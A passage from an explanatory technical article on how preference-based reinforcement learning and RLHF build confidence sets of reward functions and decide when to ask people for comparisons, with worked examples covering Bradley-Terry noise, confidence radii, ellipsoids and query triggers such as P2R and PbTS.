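# Confidence sets of reward functions in preference-based reinforcement learning and the number of comparisons they require

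## The setting: learning a task from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the numerical reward with comparisons. A person looks at two samples of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and the agent has to infer the goal from these judgements. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

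Comparisons replace a numerical reward because for many tasks nobody can write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A robot trained on a simple formula over its sensor readings will often score well without doing what anyone wanted. Yet most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. The same researchers used 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

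Each comparison takes some of a person's time, and a harder task can need thousands. There is a fair amount of theory on how many comparisons a task needs and how an agent can avoid asking for ones whose answers it could have worked out.

### Trajectories and the comparison oracle

The agent acts in episodes of H steps. At each step it observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot or the screen of a game, and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that picks actions given states. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in that episode. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how this setting applies to language models. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and many methods treat every prompt as a separate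 problem, so a trajectory is a prompt and its response.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, assume that a true reward function r* exists and gives every step a number between 0 and 1. The reward of a trajectory, r*(τ), is the sum over its steps. The value of a policy is the trajectory reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. The agent sees none of these numbers. What it can do is hand two trajectories to a comparison oracle, the field's name for whoever or whatever answers the question "which of these two is better?". One such call is a query, and the answer is a weighted coin flip:

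P(the oracle picks τ₁ over τ₂) = σ(r*(τ₁) − r*(τ₂))

The link function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. It increases with the difference and equals one half when the difference is zero. Most work uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. If two trajectories have rewards 5 and 4, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the oracle picks the better trajectory about 73% of the time. With a difference of 3, it would pick the better one about 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

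Overcoming noise of this size takes many comparisons. At a reward difference of 1, the majority of three independent answers is right only about 82% of the time, and the majority of five about 88%.

Only the difference in reward enters the formula, so adding 100 to every trajectory's reward changes no answer, and an agent can learn the reward only up to a constant. The logistic curve also flattens as the difference grows. Differences of 5 and 6 give probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%, and telling those apart takes hundreds of answers. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, measure this flattening with a constant κ, the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. For the logistic function, κ is 2 + e^H + e^(−H), where H is the largest possible difference between trajectory rewards. When H is 10, κ is about 22,000. Some theoretical work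 avoids the problem by using a linear link function, σ(x) = (x + 1)/2, with rewards scaled so that differences stay between −1 and 1.

An oracle with no noise would be worse. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify if the oracle always picks the better trajectory. For example, one policy might always produce a middling trajectory, while another produces the best or the worst trajectory with equal odds. Noiseless answers reveal only the order of the three trajectories, which is the same whether the middling one is worth nearly as much as the best or barely more than the worst. With a noisy oracle, the sizes of these gaps can be inferred from how often it picks the worse trajectory.

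People fit the model only loosely. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference in reward is very large. They also showed clips of one or two seconds instead of whole episodes. Longer clips taught the agent more per clip but less per frame, and beyond a certain length, the time a person needed to compare clips grew roughly in proportion to their length. Comparing segments is still common. For example, *UBP2* (2026), a planning method, draws segments from anywhere in the trajectory and uses a limited number of queries.

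### What costs what

Comparisons are harder to collect than episodes because they take a person's time. To teach an agent to keep level with other cars in the Atari driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues used 4 million frames of play and roughly 1,300 queries, or about one query for every 3,000 frames. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. The difference in monetary cost was smaller. They estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in minimum-wage labour, compared with about $25 for the computing.

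Judging a language model's responses takes longer than judging a two-second clip. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on curated comparisons, each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a comparison costs about $1.30 with a human label and $0.01 to $0.02 when language models both write and label it.

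Machine labels at a hundredth of the price weaken the case for saving queries in general, but much less where the thing to be learned is what particular people want, since some of the answers then have to come from those people. Banerjee and colleagues found that machine-labelled data did at least as well as human-labelled data at every budget where they trained on both. However, another language model judged the results, and their two human annotators agreed with it only about as often as they agreed with each other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared language models' labels with its own verified human labels and found 75% agreement on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. People working without such tools reached 81% and 76%. Human guidance raised the models' agreement to 87% and 77%, and adding suitable human-labelled examples for each new pair raised it to 93% and 84%.

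Episodes and comparisons are counted separately. Sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm needs before its policy comes within a small ε of optimal. Query complexity is the number of calls it makes to the comparison oracle. The query rate is the fraction of episodes (or prompts) on which it queries the oracle, so an algorithm that queries on 50 of 1,000 episodes has a query rate of 5%.

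Sample complexity ignores how badly the agent behaves on the way to a good policy. Regret measures that. In the formulation of Wu and Sun, learning proceeds in T rounds, and in round t the agent runs two policies, π⁰ and π¹, to get one trajectory from each. It then decides whether to query. Writing V* for the value of an optimal policy, V(π) for the value of policy π, and Z for a marker that is 1 in rounds with a query and 0 otherwise, the two totals are:

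Regret = sum over t of [2V* − V(π⁰ₜ) − V(π¹ₜ)]

Queries = sum over t of Zₜ

If an optimal policy earns 10 on average and the agent's two policies earn 9 and 7, the round adds 4 to the regret, whether or not the agent makes a query. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Regret and the number of queries have to be considered together, because an agent that never makes a query keeps the query count at zero but learns nothing about its task.

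### Ignorance and noise

An agent can be unsure of an answer because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks information that would settle the answer (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, since studying the coin doesn't help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because they could look the word up.

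An answer can be hard to predict because the two trajectories have nearly equal rewards or because the agent has not yet learned what the person wants. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* saw conversations in which the user asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. The rewards are nearly equal, so either response is almost equally likely to be chosen, and even after a thousand answers the next would be as unpredictable as the first. In the game Enduro, by contrast, one clip might show the agent overtaking other cars and another might show it staying level with them. An agent that has received no answers cannot tell which clip the person prefers, but the person knows, so a few queries would settle it.

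In both cases the agent's best forecast is 50%, so the forecast alone cannot separate them. The variance can. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing measures of uncertainty in reward models, uses a standard split:

total variance = variance of the candidates' forecasts + average variance of the coin flip

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely to be true. On the clarification pair, both give a probability of 0.5, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. On the driving pair, one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05. The total is again 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is epistemic and 0.05 is aleatoric. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all the noise comes from the coin flip. The reward function is fixed, so all uncertainty about it is epistemic.

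Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate between annotators on a well-known set of helpfulness comparisons. If every pair had the same reward difference and every annotator had the same hidden reward, that rate would imply that an annotator picks the higher-reward option with probability about 0.76, which corresponds to a reward difference a little above 1. Neither assumption is true, since some of the disagreement comes from people who want different things, but the estimate suggests that the worked example above is not especially pessimistic.

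It seems to follow that an agent should choose queries by epistemic uncertainty and ignore noise, but the evidence from related problems is mixed. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports an image classification test in which the epistemic uncertainty was known exactly. Choosing images by it took 47.8% fewer labels to reach a middling accuracy than choosing by total uncertainty. But in tests accompanying *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, total uncertainty was consistently a better guide than epistemic uncertainty to which labels to request. The suggested reason is that noise is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. One difference between the studies is that the first used the exact epistemic uncertainty and the second used an estimate. Neither tested comparisons of trajectories. The principle looks sound to the extent that an agent can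 measure its epistemic uncertainty, which is hard for a neural network.

### Exploring, and when to ask

The oracle can only compare trajectories that the agent has produced, since people may be unable to judge artificial ones. The agent's exploration therefore limits which comparisons it can request. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) contrasts two standard exploration strategies for ordinary reinforcement learning, both of which also apply to learning from comparisons.

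An optimistic agent considers the reward functions that are still plausible given the answers so far and picks the one that allows the highest expected total reward. It then follows the policy that is optimal for that reward function. Either the policy turns out to be good, or the answers about its trajectories provide evidence against that reward function.

Under posterior sampling, the agent draws a reward function at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the best policy for it during the next episode. As answers accumulate, the draws become more similar, so the agent explores less.

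Wang and colleagues built P-OMLE, an optimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses random draws from a posterior in the same setting.

The agent must also decide when to make a query. There are two simple rules, both poor. One is to ask about every episode. This adds nothing to the sample complexity, but the query complexity then grows just as fast. Wang and colleagues point out that training also has to stop and wait for a person each time. A million episodes at four seconds per answer would take about 1,100 hours of judging and, at Skywork's prices, cost between $100,000 and $700,000.

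Alternatively, the agent could learn the whole reward function before starting reinforcement learning. This is the standard approach for language models, and Liu and colleagues call it a two-stage pipeline. It works reasonably well there because the model already writes sensible responses before the first comparison, and because a penalty during training keeps it close to where it started. An agent that starts from nothing must produce good trajectories before it can learn their reward, and Wang and colleagues note that collecting them is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, and played endless volleys. It had optimised only the part of the reward that the early comparisons captured.

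In a better scheme, the agent must ask for comparisons throughout training, but rarely. Suppose the reward for a delivery robot depends only on how many parcels it delivers and how many vases it breaks. Once the answers establish how many delivered parcels make up for one broken vase, they also determine the preferred option in many pairs that nobody has compared, and asking about any of those pairs wastes a person's time. The agent needs a way to recognise such pairs before it asks. The confidence set, which contains every reward function that still fits the answers so far, is used to identify when earlier answers already imply the next one.

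## How comparisons narrow a set of candidate reward functions

A confidence set starts from a reward class R, the reward functions that the agent considers possible before any answer arrives. The agent scores each member of R by how badly it fits the answers so far, and keeps those whose misfit is below a limit β, the radius of the set. Wrong reward functions tend to fit worse as answers accumulate, so they drop out and the set shrinks. This method assumes that R contains the true reward r*.

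Take the delivery robot again, and suppose that a delivered parcel is worth 1 and a broken vase costs 1, 2, 3 or 5. The reward class then has four members. In a hasty trajectory the robot delivers four parcels and breaks a vase. In a careful one it delivers two parcels and breaks nothing. If a vase costs c, the hasty trajectory is better by 2 − c. The agent asks about this pair ten times, and the oracle picks the hasty trajectory three times and the careful one seven times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the four candidates fit these answers as follows:

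| Cost of a vase | Reward difference | Probability of picking the hasty trajectory | Log-likelihood of the ten answers | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −10.1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −6.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | −6.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.05 | −9.5 | 3.4 |

A candidate's misfit is the gap between its log-likelihood and the highest in the class. With a radius of 3.7, the agent discards the candidate with a vase penalty of 1 and keeps the other three. Under all three, the hasty trajectory is no better than the careful one, but the size of the difference is still uncertain and may be zero.

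This is the kind of set that P-OMLE uses. Wang and colleagues define it as

{r in R : L(r) > max L(r′) − β}, where L(r) = sum over answers of ln P(answer given r)

and the maximum runs over all r′ in R. Every answer counts as soon as it arrives, and the agent never has to repeat a question, although it did in the example. P-OMLE keeps a second set of the same form for models of the environment, since it also has to learn where its actions lead.

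### Only differences can be learned

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the answer to any comparison, so it doesn't change a function's misfit. If the set contains a function r, it also contains any function in the class that equals r plus a constant. Comparisons can therefore narrow only the differences between rewards, so an agent has to measure the disagreement among the set's functions on pairs.

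Wang and colleagues' algorithms run an arbitrary policy once, store the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a reference, and compare every later trajectory with it. The agent learns the difference r(τ) − r(τ₀). Since r(τ₀) varies between candidate reward functions, they enlarge the class in their analysis to include every function r + c with c between −H and 0. For linear rewards, this adds only one parameter.

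If the fixed reference τ₀ comes from a poor policy, comparisons with it provide little information once the agent has improved, because almost every new trajectory beats τ₀ by a margin at which the logistic curve is nearly flat. Wu and Sun instead compare trajectories from the two most recent policies.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, do without a reference. They study bandits, which are problems with episodes of a single step, and replace each reward function f with its difference function:

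Δf(τ₁, τ₂) = f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)

Two reward functions that differ only by a constant have the same difference function, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The agent can compare any pair.

Statisticians who estimate a separate score for each item usually fix the additive constant with a constraint. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that making the scores sum to zero minimises the total variance of the estimates. This constraint determines the scores only if the comparisons connect all the items. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the items as points in a network with a link for each compared pair. If the network has two groups with no link between them, all the scores in one group can shift by the same amount relative to the other group's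 without changing the fit.

### How large the radius has to be

The radius must be large enough that an unlucky run of answers does not remove the true reward from the set. The standard argument tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answers under a candidate reward divided by their probability under the true reward. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) also uses this argument.

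Suppose the true penalty for breaking a vase is 3, and a candidate sets it at 1. The ratio is multiplied by 2.72 when the oracle picks the hasty trajectory, which happens 27% of the time, and by 0.37 when it picks the careful one. The average of the two factors, weighted by how often they occur, is exactly 1. The same is true of any candidate and any pair of trajectories, because each candidate's probabilities for the two possible answers sum to 1.

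The ratio therefore starts at 1, is never negative, and does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this means a particular wrong candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever looking 20 times as likely as the truth. The bound needs to hold at every step because the agent chooses each query in light of earlier answers and updates the set after each one. A guarantee for a single sample of fixed size would not cover that.

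A large class offers more chances for some wrong candidate to get lucky. If the total risk is to stay below δ, each of the |R| candidates gets a share δ/|R|, and the threshold for the ratio becomes |R|/δ. Taking logarithms gives

β = ln(|R|/δ)

With four candidates and δ = 10%, the radius ln(|R|/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.7, as in the example. The radius grows slowly with the number of candidates, and with δ = 5% it rises from 9.9 for a thousand candidates to 16.8 for a million. P-OMLE uses a radius of c·ln(|R|T/δ), where T is the number of rounds and c is a constant that Wang and colleagues do not specify.

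Most useful classes of reward functions are infinite because their weights vary continuously. The usual replacement for |R| is a covering number N, the number of functions needed for every member of the class to be close to at least one of them. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, use this for an agent that observes noisy rewards directly. The radius of their confidence set is proportional to ln(N/δ), plus a correction for the gaps between the covering functions. The correction grows with the number of observations, so they make the gaps very small.

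For rewards that are linear in d features, Lee and colleagues give a radius with every constant in place:

β = ln(1/δ) + d·ln(max(e, 2eSL/d))

S bounds the length of the weight vector, and L measures how sharply the log-likelihood can change with the weights. For comparisons, L is at most (1 + S/2) times the number of answers. With S = 1, δ = 5% and 10,000 answers, the radius is about 24 for two features and about 670 for a hundred. The radius can be smaller if only s of the d features matter. For sparse linear models, *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) derives a set whose radius grows with s·ln(dn/s) after n observations, so irrelevant features increase it only logarithmically.

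Ben Yahmed and colleagues cover general reward classes. Their set has the same form as P-OMLE's, written with the log-loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood:

{f in R : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f̂) + β}

β = 5/2 + 60(2S + 1)·ln(N(e + ln(1 + t))/δ)

Here f̂ is the best-fitting function, t is the round, and S now bounds the absolute value of the reward itself. N is the covering number of the functions that measure how much worse each candidate predicts the answers than the true reward does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward is in the set in every round.

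The constants are large. For the four vase candidates, S = 1.5 is enough and N is at most 4, so with δ = 10% the radius after ten answers is about 1,280 instead of 3.7. Each answer raises a candidate's misfit by less than 3, so no candidate could be ruled out during the first 450 answers. If the true penalty for a vase is 3, ruling out a penalty of 1 would take about 3,200 answers on this pair, compared with about 8 at the smaller radius. Both radii are valid here, but the larger one comes from a theorem that has to hold for every bounded class and is meant to show how the radius scales. Using it as a setting in a small problem would lead to far more questions than necessary.

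Too large a radius wastes people's time, but one that is too small can leave the agent confident in the wrong reward function. With β = 0.5, the agent in the example would keep only the candidate with a vase penalty of 3. If the true penalty is 2, the oracle is equally likely to pick either trajectory, and it picks the hasty one three times or fewer in 17% of such runs. The agent would then have ruled out the true reward function, and with only one candidate left, no disagreement would prompt another query.

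### Turning comparisons into numerical labels

Wang and colleagues also build a set by scoring candidate reward functions by their squared error, as one would if the rewards were visible. The set is part of P2R (preference-to-reward), an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from comparisons. When the algorithm submits a trajectory, P2R returns a reward for it, and queries the oracle only if the functions in the set give that trajectory rewards that differ too much.

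To produce a label for a trajectory τ, P2R compares it with τ₀ m times and records the fraction of wins. It then looks for the reward difference, between −H and H, at which the link function comes closest to that fraction. If τ wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the label r̂(τ) is about 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73. The updated set is

{r in the current set : sum over labelled τ of (r(τ) − r(τ₀) − r̂(τ))² ≤ β}

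with β = ε₀²/4, where ε₀ is the accuracy that P2R aims for.

The class size does not appear in this radius. It affects m instead. With probability 1 − δ, the fraction of wins is within √(ln(2/δ)/m) of its true value. Converting the fraction into a reward magnifies the error by up to κ, the inverse of the link function's smallest slope, so the error in a label is at most

2κ·√(ln(2/δ)/m)

Wang and colleagues choose m so that every label is within ε₀/(4√d) of its true value, where d is the largest number of trajectories that can need a label. The squared errors of the true reward then add up to at most ε₀²/16, a quarter of the radius, so the true reward stays in the set. This margin matters more in P2R than in P-OMLE because P2R builds each set from the previous one, so a function that drops out never returns, whereas P-OMLE scores the whole class afresh each time.

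P2R has to repeat each comparison many times. Suppose reward differences are at most 1, only two trajectories need labels, ε₀ is 0.5 and δ is 5%. The constants in the proof then require roughly 60,000 comparisons per trajectory. A less cautious calculation, which uses the actual spread of the win rate for two trajectories of similar value, still gives about 2,000. The proof also assumes that the repeated answers are independent. In a discussion of rankings, Wang and colleagues call it improbable that one evaluator would independently rank many copies of the same two items. P2R works with existing algorithms with little modification, but a log-likelihood set makes better use of each answer.

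### Ellipsoids for linear rewards

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(τ) = w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a list of d numbers that describe the trajectory and w is an unknown list of weights. For the delivery robot, φ could hold the number of parcels delivered and the number of vases broken. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues note, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. A comparison of τ₁ with τ₂ depends only on the feature difference x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), and the agent collects these differences in a matrix:

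Σ = λI + sum over comparisons of x xᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps Σ invertible. The confidence set is

{w : (w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ β}

where ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the answers are most probable. This is an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. The shape is natural because a log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak, so weights with the same misfit lie roughly on an ellipsoid.

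Let Σ start at the identity, and let the robot's first 100 comparisons each be between two trajectories that differ by one parcel and break the same number of vases. Every x is (1, 0), so each comparison adds 1 to the top-left entry and changes nothing else. Afterwards Σ is diag(101, 1), the matrix with 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The half-width of the ellipsoid along an axis is √β divided by the square root of the matching entry:

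- parcels: 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995, times √β
- vases: 1/√1 = 1, times √β

The set is now about ten times narrower in the parcel direction but has not shrunk in the vase direction. One more parcel comparison would narrow the set by only 0.5% in the parcel direction. A single comparison between trajectories that differ by one vase would raise the vase entry from 1 to 2 and narrow the set by 29% in the vase direction.

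The same matrix gives the width of the set for any pair. Width is the largest disagreement between two members about the reward difference, and for an ellipsoid it has a closed form:

width = 2√β·√(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

If two trajectories differ by one parcel and one vase, the second square root is √(1/101 + 1), or about 1.005. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the vase. An agent can compute this before making a query, and it queries when the width is large.

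Zhu and colleagues use a small example to show why x has to be a difference. The agent has compared two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Only the second feature differs, so the comparisons give no information about the first weight. As λ shrinks towards zero, the uncertainty about either response's reward grows without limit, while the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards stays bounded. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from a policy's features when they need the value of that policy alone, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

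Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use such an ellipsoid for comparisons of whole trajectories. Their centre is a projected version of the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the estimate itself can be longer than the known bound W on the weights. They require

√((w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ)) ≤ 2κ·b

b = √λ·W + √(ln(1/δ) + 2d·ln(1 + tB/(κλd)))

where B bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector, t is the round, and the identity matrix in Σ has the weight κλ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy this in every round.

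The factor κ enlarges the radius as if every comparison lay on the flattest part of the logistic curve. Lee and colleagues avoid this by weighting each comparison by the slope of the curve at the estimated difference, so that only comparisons with lopsided predicted outcomes count for little. If ŵ values a parcel at 1, the slope is 0.197, and the 100 parcel comparisons give diag(20.7, 1) instead of diag(101, 1). The half-width for parcels is then 0.22 times the square root of the radius. This multiplier is larger than the unweighted 0.0995, but the radius no longer includes κ. The new radius grows polynomially with the bound S on the length of the weight vector, whereas κ grows exponentially with S.

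### Which sets an agent can search

To use a confidence set, an agent has to find the two reward functions in it that disagree most about a pair. It can check every candidate when the list is short, but a class can be too large for that even when its radius is modest. For example, thirty weights with ten possible values each make 10³⁰ reward functions. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 69, so the class requires relatively few answers but is far too large to enumerate.

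Linear rewards are easier because the logistic log-likelihood is concave in the weights. Wu and Sun point out that finding ŵ takes polynomial time. The log-likelihood set is also convex and the reward difference for a given pair is linear in w, so finding the difference's largest and smallest values over the set is a standard convex optimisation problem. Even with linear rewards, however, computing the quantity L in Lee and colleagues' radius can require a maximisation that is NP-hard in general, so they replace L with an upper bound that has a simple formula.

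The ellipsoid requires no optimisation, but it gives a somewhat larger set. The agent only has to invert a d × d matrix, which takes on the order of d³ operations, or td² if there are far fewer answers t than features. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a similar closed form for kernel rewards, which are linear in a possibly infinite list of features that the agent never writes out. Their formula uses a matrix with one row and one column per past comparison, so the amount of computation depends on the number of answers, not the number of features.

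No comparable method exists for general classes. With a neural network, the log-likelihood is not concave in the weights, so the set can have an irregular shape or fall into separate pieces. An optimiser may find two members that disagree, but it cannot rule out that two others disagree more. A small disagreement found this way therefore does not prove that the width is small, which an agent needs to know before it skips a query. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient computation for general classes to future work and describe it as a common problem in the literature.

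Choosing a policy is harder than measuring the width of one pair. Pacchiano and colleagues keep every policy that might still be optimal and pick the two whose average features differ most in the uncertain directions. There can be exponentially many policies even when states and actions are few. Dynamic programming normally avoids checking them one by one, but it needs an objective that is a sum over steps, and a distance measured with Σ⁻¹ is not such a sum. For this reason, Wu and Sun call earlier algorithms of this kind intractable even in small finite problems. Osband and Van Roy likewise describe optimistic search over sets of rewards and environment models as intractable, even with a planner for each single model.

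Wu and Sun replace the search with random draws of the weights from a normal distribution centred on ŵ, with a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹. In the parcel example, the weight on vases would vary about ten times as much as the weight on parcels, so the draws have the same proportions as the ellipsoid. The agent can plan for one sampled reward function with ordinary dynamic programming. It can also average over several draws to estimate the typical disagreement about a pair, which takes much less computation than finding the maximum. The method still depends on linear features, since Σ has no exact counterpart for a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues say their own ellipsoid method may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they point to heuristic approximations instead.

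## Rules that decide when to ask for a comparison

To request fewer comparisons, an agent needs a query trigger as well as a confidence set. The trigger is a test that decides whether to send a given pair to the oracle. P-OMLE, for example, uses its confidence set to steer exploration but still queries the oracle in every round. Most triggers measure how much the reward functions remaining in the confidence set disagree about the pair. Others check whether that disagreement could change what the agent does, which can lead to quite different queries.

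### P2R step by step

P2R, the interface that Wang and colleagues place between the oracle and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (the learner), works like this:

1. Put the whole reward class into the confidence set. Start two empty records, one for labels bought from the oracle and one for every label handed out.
2. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ₀ as the reference.
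3. Wait for the learner to submit a trajectory τ.
4. If τ already has a label on record, return that label.
5. Otherwise compute the width, which is the largest value of [r(τ) − r(τ₀)] − [r′(τ) − r′(τ₀)] over all r and r′ in the set.
6. If the width is below 2ε₀, take any r in the set, return r(τ) − r(τ₀) and record it as handed out. This label costs no query.
7. Otherwise compare τ with τ₀ m times, and invert the link function at the fraction of wins to get the label r̂(τ). Enter it in both records.
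8. Remove every function whose squared errors on the bought labels add up to more than β = ε₀²/4, and return r̂(τ).

The algorithm can send the m comparisons in step 7 to the oracle as one batch, so training pauses once for each trajectory that sets off the trigger, not after every episode.

Labels that P2R assigns without asking for comparisons are less accurate than those it gets by asking. As long as the true reward function is in the set, such a label is off by less than 2ε₀, because every other member is that close to the true function on τ. P2R may take the label from any member. Using the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that members assign to τ would halve the worst-case error, and P2R already has to find those two values to compute the width.

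The learner has to tolerate errors of this size, and its tolerance determines ε₀. Wang and colleagues show that for small finite problems, a learner aiming to be within ε of optimal can tolerate a reward error of ε/(4H) per step. In this setting, P2R labels single steps, with a state and an action in place of τ. If episodes have H = 10 steps and ε is 0.4, the threshold 2ε₀ is 0.01. An error of 0.01 per step shifts the value of any policy by at most 0.1, so a policy within 0.2 of the best under the distorted rewards is within 0.4 of the best under the true ones.

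Wang and colleagues also give a method for making any learner robust to small reward errors. It replaces each reward with a random payoff of plus or minus 2H that has the correct average, so a small error in the reward barely changes the probability of each payoff. The method guarantees a tolerance of one divided by the number of episodes, which is 0.0001 for a learner that needs 10,000 episodes. With a threshold this small, P2R would send almost every trajectory to the oracle unless earlier labels already determined its reward. This would lose much of the reduction in oracle queries that P2R is meant to provide.

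P2R records old labels so that each trajectory's reward stays the same during training. Suppose τ is labeled early on without a query and the set then shrinks. An arbitrary member of the smaller set could give τ a different reward, but the robustness guarantee assumes that each trajectory has one fixed error. The drawback is that a crude early label stays in use after better information has arrived. The record isn't needed to prevent repeat queries. Once P2R has queried τ, every function left in the set is within ε₀/2 of the resulting label, so no two of them differ by more than ε₀ on τ, which is below the threshold for another query.

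### A toy run

Suppose the reward class has four members, which give three trajectories the following rewards relative to τ₀:

| Candidate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let ε₀ be 0.25, so that the threshold is 0.5, and suppose for now that the oracle's labels are exact. The learner submits A. The candidates differ by 1, so P2R queries the oracle and gets the label 1. Candidates 3 and 4 are off by 1, more than the 0.125 that the radius allows, so P2R removes them. The learner then submits B. Candidates 1 and 2 differ by 1, so P2R queries the oracle again, gets the label 1, and removes candidate 2. When the learner submits C, only candidate 1 is left, so the width is 0 and P2R returns the correct label of 0 without a query.

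The order doesn't matter here because every candidate gives a reward of 1 to either two trajectories or none, so any two labels determine the third, while one label determines neither of the others. If the class had contained all eight combinations of 0 and 1, no label would have implied another, and P2R would have requested all three. The number of labels the trigger can save depends on how strongly the reward class links the rewards of different trajectories.

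Exact labels are a strong assumption, since P2R has to repeat each comparison a great many times to get even an accurate label. With only 100 comparisons, the label for A falls below 0.875 in about 28% of runs. No candidate is then close enough to the label, so the confidence set is empty, and P2R has no rule for that case.

### Average disagreement

The width depends only on the two most extreme members of the set. A reward function that barely fits the answers counts in full until it drops out, and then not at all. Wu and Sun use the average disagreement instead. Their algorithm PbTS (Preference-based Thompson Sampling) keeps a posterior, which assigns each reward function a probability given the answers so far. It makes a query when

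E |[r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)] − [r′(τ⁰) − r′(τ¹)]| > ε

where r and r′ are two independent draws from the posterior, and τ⁰ and τ¹ come from the latest policy and the one before it.

Suppose only two reward functions are still possible and they disagree by 1 about a pair. If they are equally likely, two draws differ half the time, so the average disagreement is 0.5. If one has a probability of 98%, the average is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, PbTS would no longer ask about this pair, although the width is still 1. An unlikely function can still lead to a query if the disagreement is large enough. If the two functions disagreed by 10, for example, the average would be about 0.39, which is above the threshold.

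PR-LSVI (Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration), Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear rewards, applies the same test to weights drawn from a normal distribution. With x for the feature difference φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹), it makes a query when

E |xᵀ(w − w′)| > ε, where w and w′ are independent draws from N(ŵ, σ²Σ⁻¹)

Averaging over 100 pairs of draws gives this quantity with a standard error of about 8%.

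Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, draw nothing at random for their test. Their algorithm APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization) is for contextual bandits, in which a context such as a prompt arrives and the agent picks an action such as a response. APPO picks one response uniformly at random. It then finds the response with the highest plausible advantage over the first, and makes a query when the feature difference x between the two satisfies

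‖x‖ > Γ, where ‖x‖ = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

This quantity is the ellipsoidal norm, the same square root that appears in the formula for the width of an ellipsoid. If it exceeds Γ, APPO replaces the second response with one drawn from its current policy and asks the oracle to compare the new pair. The oracle therefore does not always compare the pair whose norm exceeded Γ, and the pair it does compare may be less informative.

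### Why the linear triggers agree

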